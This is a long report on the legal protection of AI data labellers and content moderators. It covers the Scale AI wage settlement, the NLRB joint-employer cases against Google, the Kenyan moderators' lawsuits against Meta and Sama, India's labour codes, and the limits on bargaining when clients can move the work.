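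California's test for employee status is among the strictest. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, by the employment law firm King & Siegel, explains that the state presumes a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of these conditions: the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business of the same kind. A data-labelling company will struggle to prove the second, because it sells labelled data.

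Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that it had promised $25 to $40 an hour and then cut or refused pay when a project ran over its time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He also alleged that the company's software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers. Two more lawsuits followed within weeks. In one of them, workers said they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards.

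Scale AI denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who did this work while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. If 10,000 people qualified, the average payment would be $1,250 before legal fees.

The settlement suggests that Scale AI saw a real risk of losing, but no court decided whether labellers are employees. According to Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, the firm that sued Scale AI has since brought a similar case against its rival Surge AI. That complaint also concerns unpaid training and tests. Workers in many other states rely on looser legal tests, which make it easier for a company to defend classifying them as contractors.

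### When the client is not the employer

Employees normally have claims only against the company that employs them. American labour law makes an exception for a joint employer, a second company that shares an employer's duties because it controls the work. Unions have used this rule to try to make Google bargain with its contractors' employees.

In April 2023, contract workers for YouTube Music voted 41 to 0 to join the Alphabet Workers Union. Google refused to bargain, arguing that it had too little control over them to be a joint employer. The National Labor Relations Board, the US federal agency for such disputes, ruled in January 2024 that this refusal was illegal, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Must Bargain With YouTube Worker Union, US Labor Board Rules* (2024). The contract for their work ended weeks later, and the workers lost their jobs. A year later, a federal appeals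 court threw out the ruling as moot because there was no longer a contract to bargain over.

In a second case, writers and design analysts employed by Accenture Flex who work on Google's content voted 26 to 2 to unionise, and the board ruled two to one that Google was their joint employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Jointly Employs Contract Workers, US Labor Board Rules* (2024). Google still refused to bargain, and on 8 April 2026 the board ordered it to do so in NLRB's *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC* (2026). Google and the union then filed rival petitions in different appeals courts, and the choice of court may decide the outcome, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026).

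Google argued in this case that it had stopped setting wage and benefit standards for Accenture Flex in July 2024, and that this removed a critical reason for calling it a joint employer. The board refused to consider the change because it came after the original hearing. Google's argument could still discourage other clients from requiring contractors to pay well, since such a requirement may count as evidence of control and clients can deny responsibility more easily if they leave pay to the contractor. The Alphabet Workers Union accused Google of reorganising its operations to challenge the ruling.

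Neither case covers the people who rate AI answers. In 2025, during a dispute over pay and conditions, the contractor GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 workers who rated and improved the output of Google's AI products. Google responded that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their working conditions. To hold Google liable as a joint employer, the raters would have to prove that it controlled their own work.

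Workers can still bargain with the contractor, though what the client pays limits what the contractor can offer. Accenture's staff were already negotiating a second union contract with the company when the National Labor Relations Board ruled, according to CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*.

### When the client is in another country

Workers are usually covered by the labour law of the country where they do the work. The American law on minimum wages and overtime expressly excludes work at workplaces abroad. Even if Meta had hired its Nairobi moderators directly, it would not have owed them the American minimum wage, though they would have had a claim against Meta itself under Kenyan law.

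Workers who sue a foreign client with no local office must first persuade a local court that it has jurisdiction. If they win and the client has no assets in the country, they may also have to ask a court abroad to enforce the judgment. Meta's argument that it was not registered in Kenya failed, but the moderators spent time and money answering it.

Platform workers may have no local company to sue. When Scale AI's platform Remotasks closed in Kenya and Nigeria, it left workers unpaid, according to a report that Tighanimine and colleagues cite. Some of these workers may have done the same tasks for the same company as people in McKinney's case, but the $12.5 million is only for those who lived in California.

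A few laws apply to workers abroad. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to a company with an establishment in Europe even if the person whose data it handles lives in Africa. Former moderators used it to get their contracts from Sama and Teleperformance. Tighanimine and colleagues, who helped five workers make such requests, report that Sama had never given the two who worked there copies of their contracts and nondisclosure agreements. But the GDPR doesn't set a minimum wage or entitle workers to better contract terms.

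### When nobody enforces the rules

Kenya's Employment Act already requires a written contract for a job of three months or more, so the missing contracts were a failure of enforcement. One Teleperformance worker was told the job was translation but worked as a moderator. Another never received a contract, even after requesting it under the GDPR.

It took the workers from November 2024 to March 2025 to get their records. Teleperformance's online form didn't let them request access to their data and a portable copy at the same time, and one of the company's links was broken. A data protection specialist helped the workers, and Tighanimine and colleagues doubt that many people would get through the process alone. Five workers are too few to show how common these problems are.

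Secrecy makes enforcement harder, because an inspector who wants to know about working hours needs employees who aren't afraid to talk. The nondisclosure agreements at Sama covered information about employees and the company's operations, lasted for five years after the job ended, and allowed the company to seek a court order against a worker who broke them. Inspectors can at least visit an office in Nairobi, but they couldn't easily find the workplace of someone who labels videos at home for a WhatsApp organiser.

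Enforcement is slow in rich countries too. The writers at Accenture Flex voted in late 2023 and waited until April 2026 for the order against Google, which Google then challenged in court. The board also refused to make Google compensate them for what they lost because Google would not bargain, although one of the board's three members wanted to. Delay therefore costs a company little besides legal fees. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI in 2025, leaving workers to pursue their own lawsuits.

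### One moderation job in four places

Suppose an American social network needs someone to check reported videos against its rules on violence. The software and the videos are the same everywhere. After two years, the worker has PTSD and the network ends the project. By late 2026, the worker's legal position in each place was roughly this:

| | Contractor's employee in Nairobi | Platform worker in India | Employee in Germany or Spain | Contractor's employee in the United States |
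|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | No legal minimum for this job | None | National minimum wage; €13.90 an hour in Germany | $7.25 an hour nationally; $16.90 in California |
| Dismissal | Needs a fair reason, but short contracts can lapse | The platform can close the account | Needs a recognised reason, with limits on temporary contracts | Usually possible without a reason |
| Injury cover | Employer must insure against work injuries | Government schemes, still taking shape | Public insurance | Workers' compensation; rules on psychological injury vary by state |
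| Collective bargaining | Contractor must recognise a union with majority support | No legal right to bargain | Right to organise, bargain and strike | Right to bargain with the contractor |
| Claim against the client | Still before the courts | No clear route | Possible if the client in effect runs the work | Possible if the client is a joint employer |

Kenyan employees have more legal protection against dismissal than American employees. Kenyan law requires a fair reason and, for redundancy, at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. After two years, this is about a month's pay, or $238 at Sama's lowest 2025 salary. But an outsourcing company normally owes no redundancy pay if it lets a worker's short contract expire when the project ends.

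Kenyan law was written for traditional employment, and annotators whom labour platforms treat as independent contractors get no minimum wage or paid leave, according to *AI and the African Gig Economy*, a report from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

### India's labour codes

India merged 29 labour laws into four codes, on wages, industrial relations, social security and workplace safety, and brought them into force on 21 November 2025. Gig and platform workers appear for the first time, but only in the social security code. Nikkei Asia's *For India's gig workers, Modi reforms skip rights protections* (2026) reports that the other three codes exclude them, which denies them a minimum wage, a 48-hour limit on the working week and double pay for overtime.

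Under the social security code, platforms must pay 1 to 2 per cent of their annual turnover into a fund for insurance, health and maternity benefits and pensions, according to Press Information Bureau's *Labour Reforms* (2025). The payment can't exceed 5 per cent of what the platform pays its workers:

levy = the smaller of (1 to 2% × turnover) and (5% × payments to workers)

Because of this limit, a platform that pays its workers a small share of its income also contributes little. Suppose a labelling platform takes in 100 million rupees and pays its workers 15 million, about the same share as Sama's workers received of the OpenAI contract price. The limit is then 750,000 rupees, or 0.75 per cent of turnover, below the supposed minimum of 1 per cent. For a labeller who earns 10,000 rupees a month, the platform would owe at most 500 rupees a month for all benefits combined.

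A year after the code took effect, much of this system was still being built. The government issued central rules on 8 May 2026. They mainly cover sectors such as railways, mines and banking, while many other businesses come under state rules (Das, Varughese and colleagues, *Key considerations of the notified Central Rules under India's Labour Codes*, 2026). The central social security rules also cover establishments that operate in several states. Four states, Rajasthan, Bihar, Karnataka and Jharkhand, had passed their own gig-worker laws by April, according to The Wire (2026).

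The government set up a national social security board at the end of October to recommend, advise on and monitor schemes, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre notifies social security board for gig, platform and unorganised workers* (2026). The board has to track people who use several apps and work out who qualifies, which Business Standard's *Gig workers' social security* (2026) describes as difficult. To qualify, a worker must work 90 days in a year for one platform or 120 days across several. A labeller whose projects come in short bursts could easily miss these thresholds, and collecting the levy from a foreign platform with no Indian office may be harder than collecting it from a food delivery company.

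The exclusion from the other codes seems deliberate. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government would provide a minimum wage for gig workers and act against companies that classify them as independent contractors. The minister's answer described only the social security measures (Ministry of Labour and Employment, *Welfare of Gig Workers*, 2026). *Between recognition and protection* (Swaroop, 2026) argues that leaving gig workers out of the safety and industrial relations codes, and so denying them collective bargaining rights, conflicts with India's constitution and its treaty obligations. Courts could still agree, but until they do, better inspection won't give these workers a minimum wage.

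Someone employed by an Indian contractor to do the same labelling has much more legal protection. India's labour codes give employees a minimum wage and the right to be paid on time, and extend compensation to accidents on the way to work. But even employees may get no compensation for PTSD. In *How India's Labour Laws Fail To Protect Workers Behind AI Content Moderation*, Singh (2026) points out that the official list of occupational diseases includes lead poisoning and asbestosis but no psychological illness. Singh wants PTSD added to the list, and wants AI companies to share liability for injuries at their Indian contractors.

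Courts in the Philippines have been more willing to look at the actual working relationship rather than only the contract. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that delivery riders for the online shop Lazada were employees, although their contracts called them independent contractors. A home-based labeller could use the same argument, but would have to prove that a company, which may have no office in the country, controls the work through software.

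### Moderators in Germany and Spain

European moderators have stronger rights, but they have had to fight for them. In January 2024, a Barcelona court recognised a moderator's trauma as a work injury. This classification increases sick pay. After a work accident, Spanish workers receive 75 per cent of their insured pay from the following day, while sick pay for an ordinary illness normally starts on the fourth day at 60 per cent. The ruling concerned one person, so other moderators still have to show that their work caused their illness.

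German accident insurance has a gap similar to India's, because its list of occupational diseases doesn't include PTSD. In 2023, however, the Federal Social Court ruled that paramedics could get PTSD recognised as if it were on the list, because their work exposes them to far more trauma than most people experience. Moderators could make the same argument, though they see injured people on a screen rather than treating them in person.

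German and Spanish law also limit short contracts. In Germany, a temporary contract without a specific reason can last no more than two years in total, including up to three renewals. Kenya has no comparable limit, and the Sama moderator whose one-year contract was twice renewed for another year would have exceeded Germany's.

None of this guarantees that the work will stay. In 2025 Meta ended its contract with the Barcelona subsidiary of the contractor Telus, and about 2,000 people faced redundancy. Their employer had to consult their representatives and pay at least 20 days' wages for each year worked, not much more than the 15 days that Kenyan law requires. The same year, TikTok decided to close a team of about 150 moderators in Berlin and move their work to AI and contractors, even though it employed them directly. The moderators went on strike.

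Speaking out can also be risky in Germany. In 2023 Telus suspended a moderator in Essen after he described working conditions to a parliamentary committee. He was also helping to organise the election of a works council, a body that represents employees and that the employer must consult before any dismissal.

In both countries, contractors' workers may have a claim against the client. If a contractor merely supplies people and the client directs them as if they were its own staff, the workers can claim to be the client's employees, but they often lack the evidence of control they need. In Spain, a client that outsources part of its core activity can also be liable for the contractor's unpaid wages. Moderators could reasonably argue that keeping illegal content off a social network is part of the network's core activity.

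### What changes when the job crosses a border

Much of the gap in labour protection can arise even when the job stays in the client's country. If the social network moves the job from its own payroll to a contractor in California, the worker keeps the minimum wage and injury cover but loses any simple claim against the network. If the network uses a labour platform instead, the worker may lose the minimum wage and injury cover too, unless a court finds that the worker was misclassified. American data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity reported unpaid training, no benefits and sudden loss of access to work, which are also common complaints in Kenya.

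If the job moves from the California contractor to one in Nairobi, the worker gains some protection against dismissal but loses the $16.90 minimum wage. Sama's lowest salary there in 2025 came to about $1.22 an hour. Most of that difference reflects lower wages in Kenya generally, so even perfect enforcement of Kenyan law would not remove it. The worker is also much further from the client's money and records. McKinney could sue Scale AI in the city where it is headquartered, under a law that presumed he was an employee, with lawyers who could expect a share of any settlement.

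Distance can also make good laws hard to use. Kenya's requirement for a written contract is sound, but employers ignored it, and more inspections could fix that. India's exclusion of platform workers from the minimum wage is a weakness in the law itself, which only parliament or the courts can change. It is often unclear whether a foreign client is liable, so workers have to bring a test case against a company that can afford years of appeals.

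## Kenya: courts and parliament on the client's liability

Moderators in Nairobi have brought two test cases against Meta. The first began in May 2022, and no court has yet decided whether Meta owes the moderators anything. Judges have allowed the cases to go ahead and ordered temporary protection for some of the workers. Sama, the contractor in both cases, is closing down. Parliament has approved changes to a bill that would in effect free clients from claims by a contractor's workers.

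### Two lawsuits about one office

Daniel Motaung, a South African, joined Sama in early 2019 to moderate Facebook posts. He later sued Sama and two Meta companies, one American and one Irish. His allegations include human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and obstruction of a union, according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. He wants moderators in Kenya to get support similar to what Facebook offers its employees elsewhere. A month after he sued, the companies' lawyers asked the court to stop him from speaking to the press, and about 80 non-profit organisations publicly supported him.

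The second case began in March 2023, when a group of Sama's moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor taking over the work. Sama had told its moderators on 10 January that it would stop moderating content and that they would lose their jobs. The group argued that the layoffs were unlawful and were a punishment for Motaung's lawsuit. The group's size varies between documents. The title of the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), from April, implies 183 people, while a June ruling has only 43 in its title. The group now has 185 members.

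The 185 moderators are claiming 50 million shillings each, or about $72 million in total. Some press reports say they are demanding $1.6 billion, but that figure comes from a third lawsuit, which two Ethiopian researchers and a Kenyan human rights group filed in the High Court in December 2022. They accuse Facebook of spreading posts that fuelled ethnic violence during Ethiopia's civil war, and they want a fund for the victims. Nothias's overview gives this lawsuit the title of the moderators' case.

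Most rulings in the two labour cases concern procedure or temporary measures:

| Date | Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Motaung | Meta stays in the case for now, but Motaung must follow the rules for suing a foreign company |
| June 2023 | Moderators | Sama must halt the layoffs, and the companies must provide medical care until the trial |
| December 2023 | Moderators | The court refuses to hold Meta in contempt |
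| January 2024 | Motaung | Motaung may serve his claim on Meta in the United States and Ireland |
| September 2024 | Both | Meta loses its appeals, so both cases can go to trial |

### Meta's two defences

Meta argues that it is a foreign company that doesn't trade in Kenya, so Kenyan courts have no power over it and Kenya's constitution doesn't bind it. It also argues that it had no contract with the moderators, because Sama employed them. The two defences depend on different facts. A company could have a large advertising office in Nairobi without employing any moderators, or direct moderators in Nairobi from California without an office there.

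Motaung answered that Meta earns advertising revenue from Kenyan users and pays tax in Kenya. He also said that Meta supplied his tools and controlled his work, with Sama as its agent. His lawyers cited a 2021 case in which a Kenyan judge refused to remove Uber's foreign companies from a lawsuit, because the plaintiffs claimed that Uber's Kenyan company had acted for the foreign ones.

In *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023), Meta asked the Employment and Labour Relations Court to remove it from the case. On the question of employment, Judge Jacob Gakeri noted that Motaung had signed a contract with Sama and that, at first sight, Meta was not a party to it. But Motaung alleged that Meta had assigned and supervised his work, and a court could test that only by hearing evidence. Gakeri therefore thought it too early to remove Meta.

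The judge mostly agreed with Meta about whether it was present in Kenya. Motaung had to prove that the two Meta companies did business there as Kenyan company law requires, with a registered office in the country. Most of his documents were printouts from the internet, which the judge considered inadequate. The judge wrote that he was "not satisfied" that the court yet had jurisdiction over Meta. But he let the case continue because dismissing it over a procedural mistake could have been unfair to Motaung, who still had time to ask for permission to serve his claim abroad.

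This differs from Nothias's account, in which the argument about Meta's Kenyan users and advertising helped to convince the judge. Gakeri listed that argument among Motaung's submissions but found that he had not proved it. Nothias also writes that Motaung's lawyers successfully argued that Meta was a party to the employment contract, whereas Gakeri left that question for the trial. Meta still lost its bid to have the claim against it thrown out.

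Gakeri's ruling also showed how a worker might sue a client that has no office in Kenya. Under the rules, a court can permit service on someone abroad who is a "necessary or proper party" to a lawsuit against someone already served in Kenya. Sama had an office in Nairobi, so a claim against Sama could bring in Meta as well. If a foreign platform recruits a worker directly, the worker may have no local company to sue first and would then need another ground for suing in Kenya.

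Meta appealed within two weeks and later asked the Court of Appeal to halt Motaung's case in the meantime, according to a ruling published by Kenya Law (2023). Nothias describes a year of technical disputes over documents and their notarisation before Gakeri gave permission in January 2024 to serve Meta abroad. This allowed Motaung to formally notify Meta of the claim but did not decide whether the claim was right.

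### The temporary orders of June 2023

The second group needed a quick decision because Sama was about to end their contracts. Many were foreigners whose right to stay in Kenya depended on the job, and some were refugees. They asked the court to stop the layoffs and to order medical care until the trial.

A Kenyan court deciding whether to grant temporary orders first asks whether the applicants have a prima facie case, one that is more than arguable though not yet proved. The applicants must then show that, without the orders, they would suffer harm that money could not repair. If the judge is still unsure, the decision depends on which side would suffer more from the wrong order. A judge can therefore grant temporary orders and still rule against the same applicants after a trial.

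In *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), before the Employment and Labour Relations Court, the moderators gave detailed evidence about Meta's control over their work. One moderator, Mahlet Yilma, had answered an advertisement in Ethiopia for an Amharic-speaking call centre agent, and found out what the job involved during training in Nairobi. She said that Meta determined the training materials, the reviewing software, the standards of work, the number of moderators, their pay and the psychological support. Moderators had to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video, average no more than 60 seconds per item, and review 500 to 1,000 items a day.

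Some of this is ordinary quality control by a customer, but setting pay and staff numbers goes well beyond that. A court would still need the contracts and messages between the companies to check what Meta required, because a moderator may know only that Sama's managers cite Meta's rules. Sama said that an unnamed company between it and Meta had subcontracted the work to Sama. The judge remarked on how complicated the employment relationships were when some of the companies remained anonymous.

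The judge, Byram Ongaya, relied on Kenya's occupational safety law, which imposes duties on employers and on those who own or occupy a workplace. He treated the moderation software as a "digital workspace" that Meta owned and occupied. He also described Meta as the moderators' employer, separately or jointly with companies such as Sama. If higher courts accept this reasoning, a client could owe safety duties to people in an office it does not occupy, because it runs the system they log in to.

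This is the strongest language any Kenyan judge has used against Meta in the two cases, but it comes from a ruling on temporary orders, made before either side had called witnesses at a trial. The ruling had stronger evidence that the job was dangerous. Sama agreed that content moderation was inherently hazardous, though it said it had provided plenty of counsellors. The judge also had a psychiatrist's letter linking one moderator's insomnia to her work, but the much larger set of psychiatric reports came later.

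According to Nothias, the court ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and stop the redundancies, and ordered Facebook to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care. The court also told the government to review how employment law protects people who do digital work. Mc Laughlin (2023), in *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care*, notes that the attorney general and the ministries concerned had not taken part in the case.

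In August 2023 Meta agreed to confidential mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice. The parties had 21 days to settle but failed. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, said the companies kept asking for more time and were not negotiating in good faith. Outsiders can't check her claim because the talks were confidential. The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt, but it refused.

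### Did Meta tell Majorel not to hire them?

Majorel was recruiting moderators while Sama was laying them off, and about 500 jobs were at stake, according to Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs*. Former Sama moderators who applied say Majorel rejected them because they had worked at Sama. Their lawyers allege that Majorel, on Meta's instructions, told its recruiters to avoid candidates from Sama, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*.

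No court has decided whether this is true. The moderators say they received messages giving their time at Sama as the reason for rejection. Such messages would be good evidence against Majorel but much weaker evidence against Meta, since Majorel might have avoided these applicants on its own initiative. Recruiters' instructions and correspondence with Meta would show more. It would also help to compare Majorel's hiring rate for former Sama moderators with its rate for equally qualified applicants from elsewhere.

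Proof of an instruction from Meta would damage both of its positions on employment, because a client that decides whom its contractor may hire has some of an employer's power. It would also support the moderators' claim that the layoffs were retaliation. People who lost their jobs only because the supplier changed would normally be attractive recruits, since they already knew the rules and the software.

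The dispute over the redundancies also depends on who employed the moderators. Redundancy means that an employer no longer needs a job done. Sama said it was leaving content moderation to concentrate on labelling for computer vision, so its own moderation jobs did end. The moderators replied that Facebook still needed the same posts reviewed. That reply is weak unless Meta was also their employer, in which case their jobs had simply moved to another office.

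Sama offered the severance pay that the law requires, plus an extra month's salary, a flight home and a year of wellness support. The moderators objected that Sama hadn't consulted them properly and would pay only those who signed a promise not to criticise the company. They could win against Sama on those points even if Meta was not their employer.

### From the appeal to Sama's liquidation

In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempts to stop the two cases. According to Nothias, it held that it was "proper and within the jurisdiction" of the employment court to intervene. In a statement listed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit re poor working conditions*, the British non-profit Foxglove, which supports the moderators, announced that they could now take their case to trial. The ruling allowed Kenya's courts to hear the claims but left the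 question of whether Meta had employed or harmed the moderators for the trial.

Seventeen months later, people who say the work made them ill in 2019 were still waiting for the trial to begin. The Kenyan outlet Capital News reported that in February 2026 the court postponed a ruling in both cases, which delayed the trial further.

In August 2026 it emerged that another 30 former moderators were suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million. That is 120 million shillings each, more than twice what each member of the larger group claims, though courts often award much less than people ask for. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that one of the 30 accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who stepped out of line.

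*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 9 November 2026) reported on a letter telling creditors that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets. The lawsuits may well have made it harder for Sama to find customers and investors. But WHIO reported that Sama had also lost a major Meta contract that April. A company that loses its main customer may fail without any lawsuit, and Sama has an obvious reason to blame the people suing it.

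### Who could pay if the contractor is gone

If a court holds only Sama liable, the moderators will share what is left of the company with its other creditors. Kenyan insolvency law gives priority to employees' recent unpaid wages, up to a limit. Compensation for mental illness would normally rank with ordinary debts, behind loans secured on the company's property.

Holding Sama's parent companies liable instead would not be easy. Motaung's employer was a Kenyan subsidiary of a Dutch company, Samasource International BV, and the law treats the two as separate. The moderators would probably have to prove that a parent had itself harmed them. Sama's insurance could remain available after its closure, but a policy may exclude mental illness or cover far less than the moderators claim.

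This makes Meta's liability much more important. Suppose a court awarded each of the 185 moderators 5 million shillings (about $38,700), a tenth of what they claim, and that Sama's liquidator could pay 10 per cent of its debts:

| | If only Sama is liable | If Meta is jointly liable |
|---|---|---|
| From Sama for each moderator | 500,000 shillings | 500,000 shillings |
| From Meta for each moderator | Nothing | 4.5 million shillings |
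| Total for 185 people | 92.5 million shillings ($0.7 million) | 925 million shillings ($7.2 million) |

Under this kind of joint liability, the winner can collect the whole sum from either company, and the two companies must settle how to divide it between themselves. Ongaya's June 2023 ruling imposed the same liability for a much smaller sum. He ordered Meta and Sama "jointly or severally" to pay the moderators' legal costs for that application, Mc Laughlin reported.

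If Meta refused to pay, the moderators would need to find its money in Kenya, such as payments owed by Kenyan advertisers, or ask a court in the United States or Ireland to enforce the judgment. California's courts can enforce foreign judgments for money but may refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. Meta could therefore argue again that it is not present in Kenya, years after losing that argument in Nairobi.

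Sama's closure could also make the trial harder, because staff disperse when a company closes. Sama's managers know what Meta told them to do, and its files would show how Meta set targets and staff numbers. The moderators' lawyers will want the liquidator to preserve those files and Meta to disclose its own copies.

The same question applies to people who did other work for Meta at Sama. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Grace told Tech Policy Press that all the work on Meta's AI products was done on Meta's software and that Sama only tracked time. If that is accurate, Meta directed much of the day's work through its software, but this wouldn't settle who employed the labellers, because Sama hired them, paid them and decided when to lay them off.

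### What the bill would change

President William Ruto told representatives of Sama in December 2024 that the company had come to him about its legal troubles. He said the government had changed the law so that nobody could take them to court again, as Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) reported in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* ("Opaque agreements between Nairobi and big tech"). But parliament was still debating the change more than a year later. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 contains at least two measures that matter for data workers, with conflicting effects.

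Clause 10 would widen the definitions of "employee" and "employer" in the Employment Act to include remote workers, especially those in outsourcing and IT-enabled services. Kimani Ichung'wah, the National Assembly's majority leader, told lawmakers in July 2026 that the old law was written for workers with a letter of appointment and a physical workplace, allAfrica reported. He argued that this made it hard for companies to engage remote workers, and that a clear legal framework would create jobs with local and foreign clients for young Kenyans.

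That could help someone who labels images at home for a contractor and has no clear status. It would help much less if a platform could still call that person self-employed, or if nobody could identify the employer. Ichung'wah also said that a remote worker doesn't necessarily need a letter of appointment. Employers already ignore Kenya's rule on written contracts, and a worker without a letter has more trouble proving who hired them and on what terms. Clause 10 would be more useful if it required an electronic contract naming the employer.

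The other measure is a set of amendments that parliament approved in August 2026. They make outsourcing companies such as Sama liable for workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. Otieno and colleagues, whose article is the only detailed account of this vote, conclude that the change does not help Sama but in effect releases Meta and other clients from legal responsibility. This effect is almost the opposite of what Ruto had told Sama.

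There is a reasonable case for making the contractor the main employer. The contractor hires the workers, sets their shifts and can see when someone is ill. Workers benefit from knowing whom to sue, and clients can price contracts better if they know which risks they are taking on. Kenya also competes with India and the Philippines for outsourcing, and a client facing years of litigation in Kenya may choose another country. If enough clients did so, workers would be out of work even if their legal rights were strong.

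But a law could give clients certainty without freeing them from all liability. It could hold the contractor responsible first and make the client pay whatever the contractor can't, or it could require insurance or a deposit before a contractor takes on hazardous work. Covering the 260 moderators whom Sama planned to lay off would cost about $320,000 a year at the illustrative rate worked out earlier, 61 cents an hour for treatment and lost pay. The true cost could be several times that, but a client could know the price of the insurance before signing a contract.

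Ichung'wah's arguments also support Clause 10 more than they support the August amendments. A remote worker can become an employee while the client keeps some responsibility. American, German and Spanish law can each make a client liable in some circumstances, such as when it controls the work. If Kenya excluded the client even when it closely directed the workers, its rule would be weaker than the rules in those countries.

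### What workers object to

Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* reports that gig workers have asked the government to amend three clauses of the bill, which they say favours foreign investors over Kenyan workers. James Oyange, a former moderator, told Otieno and colleagues that the government had left moderators on their own and sided with big technology companies.

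Otieno and colleagues identified at least 12 meetings, agreements and partnerships since 2023 between the government and companies including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and TikTok. These show that technology companies have good access to officials, but not that Meta or anyone else asked for the change on liability. A government that wants outsourcing jobs has its own reasons to reassure clients.

The Oversight Lab wants the government to do the opposite. Ngugi reported in November 2026 that it was calling for investigations into the companies and tighter outsourcing rules. It objects that workers now have to pursue a contractor and cannot pursue the company that benefits from their work. Sama's liquidation makes this objection more pressing, because a law that holds only the contractor responsible does little for workers whose contractor has no money left.

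### Where the bill stands

It is unclear whether the business laws bill has become law. Ruto signed four bills in September 2026 and six more on 26 November, according to allAfrica, but this bill was not among them. He may have signed it on another date, or it may have become law without his signature, which Kenya's constitution allows if the president neither signs a bill nor sends it back to parliament within 14 days of receiving it.

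The Cabinet also adopted an outsourcing policy in mid-2026. Such a policy can guide ministries and public spending, but only legislation can remove a worker's right to sue, and judges can strike down legislation that violates the constitution. Article 41 of the constitution gives every person a right to fair labour practices, so workers would have a serious argument against a law that kept them from suing a company that in practice managed their work.

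Even if the bill has become law, it may not end the existing lawsuits. Kenyan courts generally presume that a new law does not affect earlier claims unless it clearly provides otherwise. The moderators also rely on the constitution and on safety law, which a change to the Employment Act might not affect. The bill therefore poses a greater risk to people who start moderating in Nairobi next year than to Motaung.

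## Bargaining when the client can move the work

Workers can also organise and demand better terms from their employer without waiting for courts and parliament. But if they ask for too much, the client can take the work elsewhere. A short calculation gives a rough idea of the limit.

### The most that workers at one site can win

A client that cares only about cost will stay at a site as long as staying is cheaper than leaving. The highest hourly labour cost that workers there can win is therefore roughly:

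ceiling = hourly labour cost at the next-best site + (cost of moving per worker / hours left in the project)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that labour costs $2.00 an hour at another site, moving costs $600 per worker, and 1,500 hours of work remain for each worker. The ceiling on hourly labour costs at the current site is then $2.00 + $600/1,500, or $2.40. The client would lose $150 per worker by leaving if the current site charged $2.30, and save $150 if it charged $2.50.

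The $600 covers hiring and training a replacement and correcting a beginner's mistakes. This figure may be too high, because two weeks' wages for a trainee at Sama's lowest 2025 salary are about $110. Standardised tasks help keep the replacement cost low.

The ceiling changes a good deal with the circumstances:

| | Hourly cost elsewhere | Cost of moving | Hours left | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
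| Starting example | $2.00 | $600 | 1,500 | $2.40 |
| Rare language or skill | $2.50 | $1,500 | 1,500 | $3.50 |
| Deadline close | $2.00 | $600 | 300 | $4.00 |
| Same $3.00 minimum at both sites | $3.00 | $600 | 1,500 | $3.40 |
| Labour platform with no cost of moving | $2.00 | $0 | 1,500 | $2.00 |

Speaking a rare language protects workers less than one might expect, because a contractor can move speakers between countries, as Sama did when it brought a Nigerian moderator to Kenya. A close deadline raises the most that workers can win per hour, but over the rest of the project each worker still can't win more than $600 above the cost of doing the work elsewhere, unless a delay would also cost the client money. A common minimum protects workers for longer, but only if it covers every site the client would consider.

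The client compares prices rather than wages, so a contractor could pay for a raise out of its own margin without giving the client a reason to leave. For simple labelling, the client's next-best option may be software instead of another site, which would lower the most a contractor could charge before the client moved the work.

### Why pay can stay below the ceiling

Workers may earn less than the ceiling because they have few other jobs to go to. Economists call an employer's resulting control over wages monopsony power. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, measure it by the elasticity of labour supply to a single firm, η, which is the percentage change in the firm's workforce divided by the percentage change in its wage. If η is 2, a firm that cuts wages by 10 per cent loses 20 per cent of its workers. In the simplest model, the most profitable wage is:

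wage = η / (1 + η) × the value that an extra worker produces

At an elasticity of 2, the worker gets two thirds of that value. Most estimates across industries and countries are between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2.

Estimates for online tasks are far lower. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay strangers to do small tasks such as labelling a picture. It analysed a large set of advertised tasks and five experiments that randomly varied pay. Both methods gave an elasticity of about 0.1, so someone who cut pay by 10 per cent would lose only about 1 per cent of the workers. This is surprising, since a worker can switch tasks with a click. *Market power and artificial intelligence work on online labour markets* found similar elasticities of 0.06 to 0.15, with higher ones for expert projects.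 Workers on AI projects there earned about 3 per cent more than others.

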